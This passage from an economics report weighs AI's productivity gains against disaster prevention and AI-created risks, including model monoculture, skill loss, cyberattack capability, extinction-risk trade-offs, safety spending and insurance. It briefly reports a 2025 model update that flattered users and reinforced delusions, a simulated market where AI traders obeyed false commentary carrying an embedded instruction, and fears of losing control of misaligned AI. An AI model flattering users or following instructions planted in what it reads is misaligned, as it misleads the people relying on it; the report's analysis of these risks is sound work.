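| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 13.4 | under 1% | 1% | 1% |

Removing a quarter of the drag from disasters would add 0.07 to 0.10 points to growth, slightly more than Acemoglu's TFP estimate and slightly less than his GDP estimate. Nearly all the other estimates are much higher. Even ending all disasters would add less than the economists' median forecast.

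The result depends most on the productivity estimate, which varies more than 200-fold across the table. The gain from prevention can't vary nearly as much because it can't exceed the whole drag. The wide range of productivity estimates also matters to anyone unsure which one to believe, because even a 1 percent chance of the extreme scenario adds an average of 0.13 points a year to growth for as long as that growth lasts, more than removing a quarter of the drag would.

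The most important assumption about prevention is how AI affects war. Wars caused 54 to 70 percent of the permanent losses in the historical data. If AI had no effect on wars, it would have to prevent 54 to 83 percent of all other disaster losses to remove a quarter of the total, or 22 to 33 percent to remove a tenth. There is little evidence that AI prevents wars, so a tenth seems a more reasonable guess than a quarter.

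Prevention does better over longer periods if the productivity gain comes only once. Suppose AI gives GDP a single boost of 1 to 1.5 percent within a decade. Removing a quarter of the disaster drag for 50 years would make people 3.6 to 5.4 percent richer, and even removing a tenth would make them 1.4 to 2.1 percent richer.

But this combination is unlikely, because an AI able to stop wars and pandemics for half a century could probably do far more than 5 percent of the economy's tasks. The exceptions are narrow tools such as weather models, which can reduce losses but do little else.

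### Poor countries

In the poorest countries, years when the economy shrank reduced average growth by about 1.63 percentage points a year between 1950 and 2011, compared with 0.37 points in the richest. If AI removed a tenth, a quarter or half of that loss, the poorest countries would grow 0.16, 0.41 or 0.82 points faster a year. Removing a quarter would make them about 23 percent richer after 50 years than they would otherwise be.

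AI may also raise productivity less in poor countries, which would make preventing disasters relatively more important there. The productivity estimates in the table are mostly for the United States, and many depend on AI doing office work, which is a smaller part of a poor economy. If poor countries got half of the American benefit, the economists' forecast would imply 0.25 to 0.4 extra percentage points of growth a year, no more than they would gain from removing a quarter of their losses from economic contractions. But AI could raise productivity more where doctors, teachers and engineers are scarce.

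The conclusion depends mainly on how much of a bad year's loss is permanent. If poor countries later regain half of what they lose, removing a quarter of those losses raises growth by about 0.2 points instead of 0.41.

### Welfare in place of growth

Preventing disasters ranks higher when judged by welfare than when judged by growth. With risk aversion of 4, people in Barro's model would value an end to disasters as much as an extra 1.7 percentage points of annual growth. That value is proportional to how often disasters happen, so reducing their frequency by 10%, 25% or 50% would be worth 0.17, 0.43 or 0.85 points, respectively.

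By this measure, preventing a quarter of disasters ranks above Acemoglu's estimate and both of Jones and Tonetti's figures based on historical patterns. It roughly equals Korinek and colleagues' modest scenario and ranks far below the faster scenarios.

Here too, the answer depends most on whether losses last. If every disaster permanently cost a country 40 percent of its income, ending disasters would add about 2.1 percentage points to annual growth. If countries regained half of each loss, ending disasters would add only 0.54 points. In that case, making disasters a quarter less frequent would add 0.14 points, about the same as Acemoglu's GDP estimate.

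Counting deaths raises the value of prevention further. If a pandemic as deadly as the 1918 flu came once every 400 to 800 years, ending that risk would be worth about $260 to $525 per person a year, valuing each life at $10 million. That is around 0.3 to 0.6 percent of US GDP per person, similar to the total TFP gain Acemoglu expects from a decade of AI.

But if deaths in disasters count, deaths from ordinary diseases must count too. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's help with cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's could matter more for well-being than its effect on growth. About 0.9 percent of Americans die each year. Cutting those deaths by 1 percent would be worth about $900 per person a year by the same method, more than ending the risk of another 1918 flu. This comparison somewhat overstates the value of medical research, because most people who die in an ordinary year are old,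 while the 1918 flu killed many young adults. Preventing disasters therefore matters more than modest gains in output, but not necessarily more than better medicine.

### Why the two effects overlap

No calculation can divide AI's benefits exactly between productivity and prevention. The simplest reason is that the two gains compound. In the imaginary economy that starts at $10,000 per person, half a point of extra growth adds about $5,700 to income after 50 years, and avoiding the collapse adds about $5,800. Doing both adds about $13,250. The remaining $1,750 can't be credited to either one alone, because avoiding a 20 percent loss saves more money in a richer country.

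Higher productivity can also reduce the damage from disasters. A richer country can afford stronger buildings, spare hospital beds and larger grain reserves, so it loses a smaller share of its income to the same storm or virus. If AI made a poor country rich enough to build a reliable power grid, the drop in blackouts would look like disaster prevention in the data, even though it resulted from higher productivity.

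A single discovery may both prevent disasters and raise productivity. A monsoon forecast helps a farmer choose the best crop in a good year and avoid ruin in a bad one. A faster way to design vaccines for pandemics might also lead to cancer treatments. Software that finds programming errors saves engineers time and closes gaps that attackers could use.

The weak-link assumption that makes AI's productivity gains small also makes protecting essential services more valuable. Jones warns that damaging one link in a chain can be very costly. With an η of 0.3, perfecting a task that makes up 2 percent of GDP adds less than 1 percent to output. If a disaster halves the output of that task and nobody can move workers or machines to replace it, total output falls by about 3.3 percent. If the disaster destroys 90 percent of it, total output falls by about half. In practice people would find substitutes,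 but a disaster may leave them little time to do so.

### How to measure disasters that didn't happen

Higher productivity eventually appears in the national accounts, but no statistical agency records the wars and pandemics that a country avoided. Suppose AI cut the yearly chance of an economic disaster by a quarter, from 2.4 to 1.8 percent. Researchers would need about 3,700 country-years of data to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance threshold. If disasters struck each country independently, 190 countries would supply that much data in about 20 years. But world wars and global depressions hit many countries at once, so 20 years of data would contain far less information than this calculation assumes.

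Comparing countries that use AI warning systems with countries that don't could also mislead. Aid agencies may install the systems first where the danger is greatest, so the systems would seem to be associated with more disasters. If rich countries buy them first, the systems would seem to work even if they had no effect.

Smaller events are much easier to study. Suppose 20 percent of local disease outbreaks normally spread to a second district, and AI lowers that to 15 percent. This is also a reduction of a quarter, but researchers could detect it with fewer than 400 outbreaks. But a system good at containing ordinary outbreaks might still fail against a new virus that spreads before anyone has symptoms.

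Governments could learn more if they planned how to measure a tool's effects when they introduced it. If they can't give it to every district at once, they could choose the first districts by lottery, much as the researchers in Telangana chose which villages received monsoon forecasts. Where a lottery is impossible, they could compare districts just above and below an alert threshold. For example, if a system sends a flood alert when the estimated risk is above 50 percent, districts at 49 and 51 percent face almost the same danger, but only those at 51 percent get the alert. Lower losses in the alerted districts would be good evidence that the alert helped.

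Researchers would also need dated records of each forecast, who received it and what they did next. Without those records, nobody could tell a warning that prevented a famine from a false alarm.

Insurance prices could show earlier whether AI is reducing physical damage. If AI reduced flood losses, competing insurers should eventually charge less for the same cover. Premiums also change with building costs and the supply of capital, so researchers would have to compare similar places with and without the tool. Preventing world wars could bring the largest benefit, but that benefit would also be the hardest to verify, because there is no such insurance market and no large set of smaller cases to count.

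## When AI adds more risk than it removes

Even a complete record of the disasters AI prevented would leave out the ones it caused. To compare the two, take each kind of disaster and multiply its yearly probability, p, by its log loss, −ln(1 − b), where b is the permanent loss. AI lowers the disaster drag only if

sum of p × [−ln(1 − b)] with AI < sum of p × [−ln(1 − b)] without AI

Both sums cover every hazard, including any that exist only because of AI. A country could fail this test and still grow faster if AI raised productivity by more than it raised the drag, but the faster growth would then come from productivity, not prevention.

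### How small a new danger cancels the gain

Using the middle of the historical range, preventing a quarter of all disaster losses would add about 0.0875 percentage points to annual growth, and preventing a tenth would add 0.035 points. The table shows how likely a new kind of disaster would have to be each year to cancel those gains.

| Permanent loss from the new disaster | Cancels the gain from preventing a quarter | Cancels the gain from preventing a tenth |
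|---|---|---|
| 16% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 500 |
| 50% | 1 in 800 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 80% | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 4,600 |

A 16 percent loss is close to the average in Nakamura and colleagues' data. If a disaster of that size has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year, there is a 90 percent chance that none will happen in 20 years. People could therefore credit AI with a benefit that the new danger had cancelled.

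AI could add risk through biological attacks, escalation in a military crisis and cyberattacks on banks. Relying on AI could also have several side effects that add risk, even if nobody intends any harm.

### When many users make the same mistake

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three companies supply the models behind more than 80 percent of business uses of advanced AI. In 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, and many people found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. The mistake was easy to notice and undo, and the company reversed it about a week later. A failure in ordinary software has already been more costly. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals.

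Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose N models make errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first part shrinks as the number of models grows, but the second part doesn't. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) estimated the second part in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* by giving seven models 64 trading scenarios. They subtracted from each response whatever the gap between an asset's price and its true value could explain, then compared the remainders. Averaging the responses of even a very large number of such models would remove only about half of the variance. More capable models behaved more alike. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference, though with only seven models that result is tentative.

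In a simulated market, AI traders with accurate information kept the price closer to its true value than random traders did. Then every AI trader received the same false commentary, which put the asset's value 25 to 30 percent lower than it seemed. In a market made up entirely of AI traders, pricing errors reached five to seven times the level in a market without them. This was a harsh test, because real traders see conflicting news and the commentary included an instruction to use the lower value.

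Individual users have little reason to prevent this. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that using the same method can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off.

### Protection that invites exposure

After Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, Congress approved a large system of levees. Planners expected most of the benefit to come from new building on the protected land. Developers did build there, and the defences failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005.

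Suppose a town has $1 billion of wealth, including $100 million of buildings on a flood plain, and a 4 percent yearly chance of a flood that destroys them. A levee cuts the chance to 1 percent, but people then move $300 million of their wealth into new buildings behind it. The average loss is still $4 million a year, but the disaster drag rises by about a fifth, because one loss of 40 percent does more damage to compound growth than four losses of 10 percent. The new buildings may still be worth having if the land is productive enough.

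In 2014 the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov described a similar effect in finance, which they called the volatility paradox. In their model, banks borrow more when the economy's underlying risks fall, so the danger of a crisis remains. For example, suppose a bank holds enough capital to cover twice the usual yearly swing in the value of its assets. If that swing falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, the bank cuts its capital from 8 percent of its assets to 4 percent, and a 5 percent loss that it could once have survived now ruins it. The United States had two decades of unusually steady growth before 2008, and by the end of them the investment bank Lehman Brothers had about $30 of assets for every dollar of its shareholders' capital. Steady growth was only one of the reasons, since regulators also allowed banks like Lehman to borrow that much.

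AI warnings could lead people to take more risks. In the Telangana trial, good news about the monsoon led farmers to plant more land, so they had more to lose in a flood. Nobody has measured whether people who rely on AI warnings take on enough extra risk to cancel the benefit.

### Lost skills and spare capacity

People who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without AI, they found growths in 22 percent of patients, down from 28 percent before the centres introduced it. The study wasn't a randomised trial, so differences between patients might explain some of the fall.

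*Cognitive Debt* (2026) presents an economic model in which people rely on AI too much. Handing their thinking to AI saves them effort, but it also runs down a stock of human skill that everyone depends on in an emergency. They over-rely on AI because they ignore this harm to others. The model shows how this could happen, but not how large the effect is.

Better forecasts can also reduce spare capacity. Suppose a hospital keeps 30 days of a drug in stock because deliveries are unpredictable, and AI lets it manage safely with five. If deliveries then stop for three weeks, the hospital goes 16 days without the drug, whereas the 30-day stock would have lasted. In 2021, carmakers with thin stocks had to halt production lines when inexpensive chips ran short.

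### Harms that arrive before the benefits

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks. A company can't produce much more unless every essential task goes well, while an attacker needs to damage only one. His example of a weak link is a rubber seal on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because cold weather had stiffened the seal.

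Events in 2026 fit this argument. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic announced in April that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Company executives surveyed that year said AI had done little for productivity in the previous three years. But the ability to find flaws also helps defenders, so the timing alone doesn't show that AI does more harm than good.

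In Jones and Tonetti's model, weak links hold back explosive growth for 75 years. Princeton BCF, the university's finance centre, suggests in its summary of a talk on the model that this delay may give humanity time to solve AI's existential risks. That holds only if the danger grows as AI spreads through the economy. If the danger depends on what the most capable AI model can do, slow adoption by offices and factories provides no extra time.

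### Why extinction needs its own calculation

Some researchers fear that people could lose control of AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs, and that this could lead to human extinction. The formula for disaster drag doesn't work for extinction. The log loss is 0.7 for a permanent loss of half of income, 4.6 for a loss of 99 percent, and infinite for a loss of everything. The formula would therefore give the same infinite drag for a one-in-a-trillion chance of extinction as for a one-in-ten chance.

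Multiplying probability by loss can make extinction risk look too easy to offset. A yearly extinction risk of 0.1 percent would count as 0.1 percentage points of lost growth, which a modest rise in productivity could offset. But a society that accepted this risk for a century would have about a 10 percent chance of going extinct. Its growth statistics would show no loss as long as it survived.

Economists have therefore asked how much extinction risk people should accept in return for the benefits AI could bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction each year it is used. He stresses that he made these numbers up. In this example, people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the annual risk. In the United States,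 a year of life is worth about $250,000, or six years of consumption.

How long people should use the AI depends heavily on their risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, the value of life rises slowly as people get richer, and they should use the AI for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, they should never start using it, even if γ is 1.

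His second model has a one-time risk of extinction when people adopt the AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking. "Longer lives" means that AI also halves the yearly death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
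| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or more, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk of extinction, because well-being has an upper limit and rich people are already near it. Longer lives matter much more because extra years don't lose their value in the same way. If AI would double everyone's lifespan and people cared only about the total number of years lived, they would accept up to a 50 percent chance of extinction.

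That conclusion will strike many people as reckless, and Jones gives two reasons for caution. His models treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 10 percent of people, though many would consider the first much worse. They also leave out the option of waiting. If people could get the same cures ten years later at half the risk, they might do better to wait than to accept or reject the AI today.

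### Two very different estimates

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year with growth of up to 40 percent in an economy run by AI. If AI raises growth to 30 percent and people discount the future by 3 percent a year, they should accept up to a 45 percent chance of immediate extinction with a γ of 1, but only about a 1 in 100,000 chance with a γ of 2. Jones's limit with a γ of 2 is thousands of times higher.

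Most of the gap comes from how much further each model lets well-being rise. With a γ of 2, Jones sets today's well-being at six-sevenths of the maximum, to match what Americans will pay to avoid a risk of death. At the same γ, Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people already have more than 99.99 percent of the maximum, so AI could add almost nothing. They also imply that a year of life is worth about 47,000 years of consumption, far from anything economists have observed. With a γ of 1, the figure is about 11 years, so their results for that case deserve more weight.

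Growiec and Prettner also consider whether AI could lower the risk of extinction from other causes. It might design vaccines or help countries give up nuclear weapons, but it might also help people create deadly diseases. They argue that the extinction risk from AI itself is several orders of magnitude greater than the risks it could remove. The forecasts they cite show a smaller difference. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 17 percent, with 10 percentage points from AI. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus put it at 9 percent, with 8 points from AI. On Ord's figures, an AI that removed every other danger would offset about two-thirds of the risk it added.

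### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive in any case. In his main example, it brings a 1 percent chance of extinction in ten years' time. Safety work could eliminate at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would eliminate half of this removable part. People who care only about their own lives should then spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which would lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

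The amount is so large because, at $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth more than a year's GDP per person. But the result also depends on safety spending reducing the risk. Jones ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in the other third. Spending nothing is best when the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. In the main example, the best amount would be zero if the risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent.

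In a 2026 talk, Jones said that spending a third of 1 percent of US GDP, or about $100 billion, would be easy to justify. That is far below the model's average but much more than anyone was spending when Growiec and Prettner reviewed the evidence.

Growiec and Prettner's estimates are much larger. With a γ of 1, people would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. This is less extreme than it sounds, because the economy in that example grows by 30 percent a year, which would return people to their old standard of living in about seven years.

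### Doubts about the size of the risk

Expert estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction range from zero, according to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to nearly 100 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 researchers in which the median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With a γ of 2, Jones's limit on acceptable extinction risk is 4.9 percent for an AI that raises growth to 10 percent, so these estimates are too imprecise to settle whether such an AI is worth the risk.

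Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can price the risk of house fires because they have records of many fires, and astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids because they understand how asteroids move. For extinction caused by AI, there are no past cases and no accepted theory from which to calculate the risk. People who forecast ordinary events well may also be poor at forecasting very rare ones, and nobody can check whether they are.

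Share prices can't supply the missing number. In Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, investors buy AI shares partly as protection against losing their incomes to AI, but a higher risk of extinction makes that protection less valuable. After extinction, nobody would be left to collect. (Chen had AI agents write most of the paper and points out several of its errors himself.)

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) raises a different objection, that work like Jones's assumes an AI with the wrong goals would harm people. An AI that gained from trading with people would have a reason to keep them alive, though that reason would weaken if machines could do everything people do at a lower cost.

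The same paper cites research in which faster technological progress lowers the total risk by bringing safety sooner. Suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year until someone invents a reliable protection. The total risk is 4.9 percent if that takes 50 years and 2.5 percent if it takes 25. But the gain disappears if moving twice as fast also doubles the yearly risk.

Uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, but it doesn't make the risk small. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) accept that analysts can't list everything that might go wrong. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance experts, working separately, estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The US government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. One of its scenarios specifies the wind direction and the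 street corner in Atlanta where a radioactive car bomb explodes. The proposed method could reveal neglected dangers and show that some frightening scenarios are implausible, but it can't confirm the resulting probabilities.

### Diverse systems and tested fallbacks

Buying models from several companies protects users if one company's service fails. Trout and colleagues say that most developers who build products on these models already keep a backup from another supplier. Using several suppliers offers less protection against errors that their models share. Ross and colleagues found that models from different companies behaved alike, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) attributes such similarities partly to overlapping training data.

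Adding a different kind of method reduces error more than adding another similar model. Suppose the correlation between the models' errors is 0.5. Averaging any number of them then removes at most half of the variance. Adding one independent method that is only as accurate as a single model raises that limit to two-thirds, if users give it a third of the weight. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) recommends using conventional calculations alongside several language models for investment. Weather forecasters similarly keep a physics-based model running alongside an AI one.

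Fallbacks also need to be separate from the system they replace. In 2017 the NotPetya cyberattack wiped nearly every copy of the data that the shipping company Maersk used to run its network. One copy survived only because a power cut had disconnected an office in Ghana, and Maersk rebuilt its network from that copy. An organisation can test whether it could cope without its AI by turning it off for a day and having staff do the work. The Polish results suggest that staff need this practice regularly, but there is little direct evidence yet on how often, or on how much it would reduce losses.

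### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic initially withheld Mythos from the public and gave operators of essential systems early access so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. Trout and colleagues report that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 with the model's help, compared with 258 in all of 2025. This is good evidence that a head start lets defenders repair far more flaws, but it doesn't show that successful attacks became rarer. The advantage also lasts only until another company or an open-weight model catches up.

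Competition makes it harder for companies to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which the companies most worried about a rival's poor safety standards have the strongest reason to race. A voluntary delay can therefore break down even if every company takes the danger seriously.

### Liability and insurance

Investors may also ignore the risks they create together. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models investors who each treat the overall level of AI risk as fixed, although their combined investment raises it. In the model, they therefore build more AI than would be best for society.

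Making companies pay for the harm they cause would give them a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a company worth $100 billion creates a 0.1 percent yearly chance of $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $100 million a year. Liability gives it a tenth of the incentive it should have. The incentive to prevent extinction is even weaker, since nobody would be left to sue. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil therefore proposes extra damages when a company causes a smaller accident that could have become a catastrophe. Jones raises the possibility of funding safety research with a tax on AI chips, which could be collected before any accident happened.

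Insurers could also encourage caution by charging careless customers more. Trout and colleagues give several historical examples, though Trout works for a company that insures AI. US insurers helped found a laboratory in 1894 to test electrical equipment for fire risk, and later required its mark as a condition of cover. Worker injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after states had required employers to insure their workers. Better machines and new laws also contributed, so these examples don't show how much insurance achieved. But insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to avoid lawsuits.

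In March 2026, more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that neither mentioned the risk nor charged for it. If insurers suddenly withdrew that cover after a large AI failure, they could make the damage worse. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers stopped covering terrorism, which halted construction projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in. Deaths and destroyed property made up only about $56 billion of the estimated $150 billion loss, in 2026 dollars. Much of the rest came from customers staying away out of fear.

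Insurance policies written specifically for AI still have low limits, in the tens of millions of dollars. For larger losses, Trout and colleagues point to the US system for nuclear accidents. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear companies share the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. Sharing losses gives each company a reason to monitor the others' safety. No accident has yet been large enough to require the companies' shared funds, so the system is better evidence that insurers will cover a dangerous technology than that they can pay for a catastrophe.
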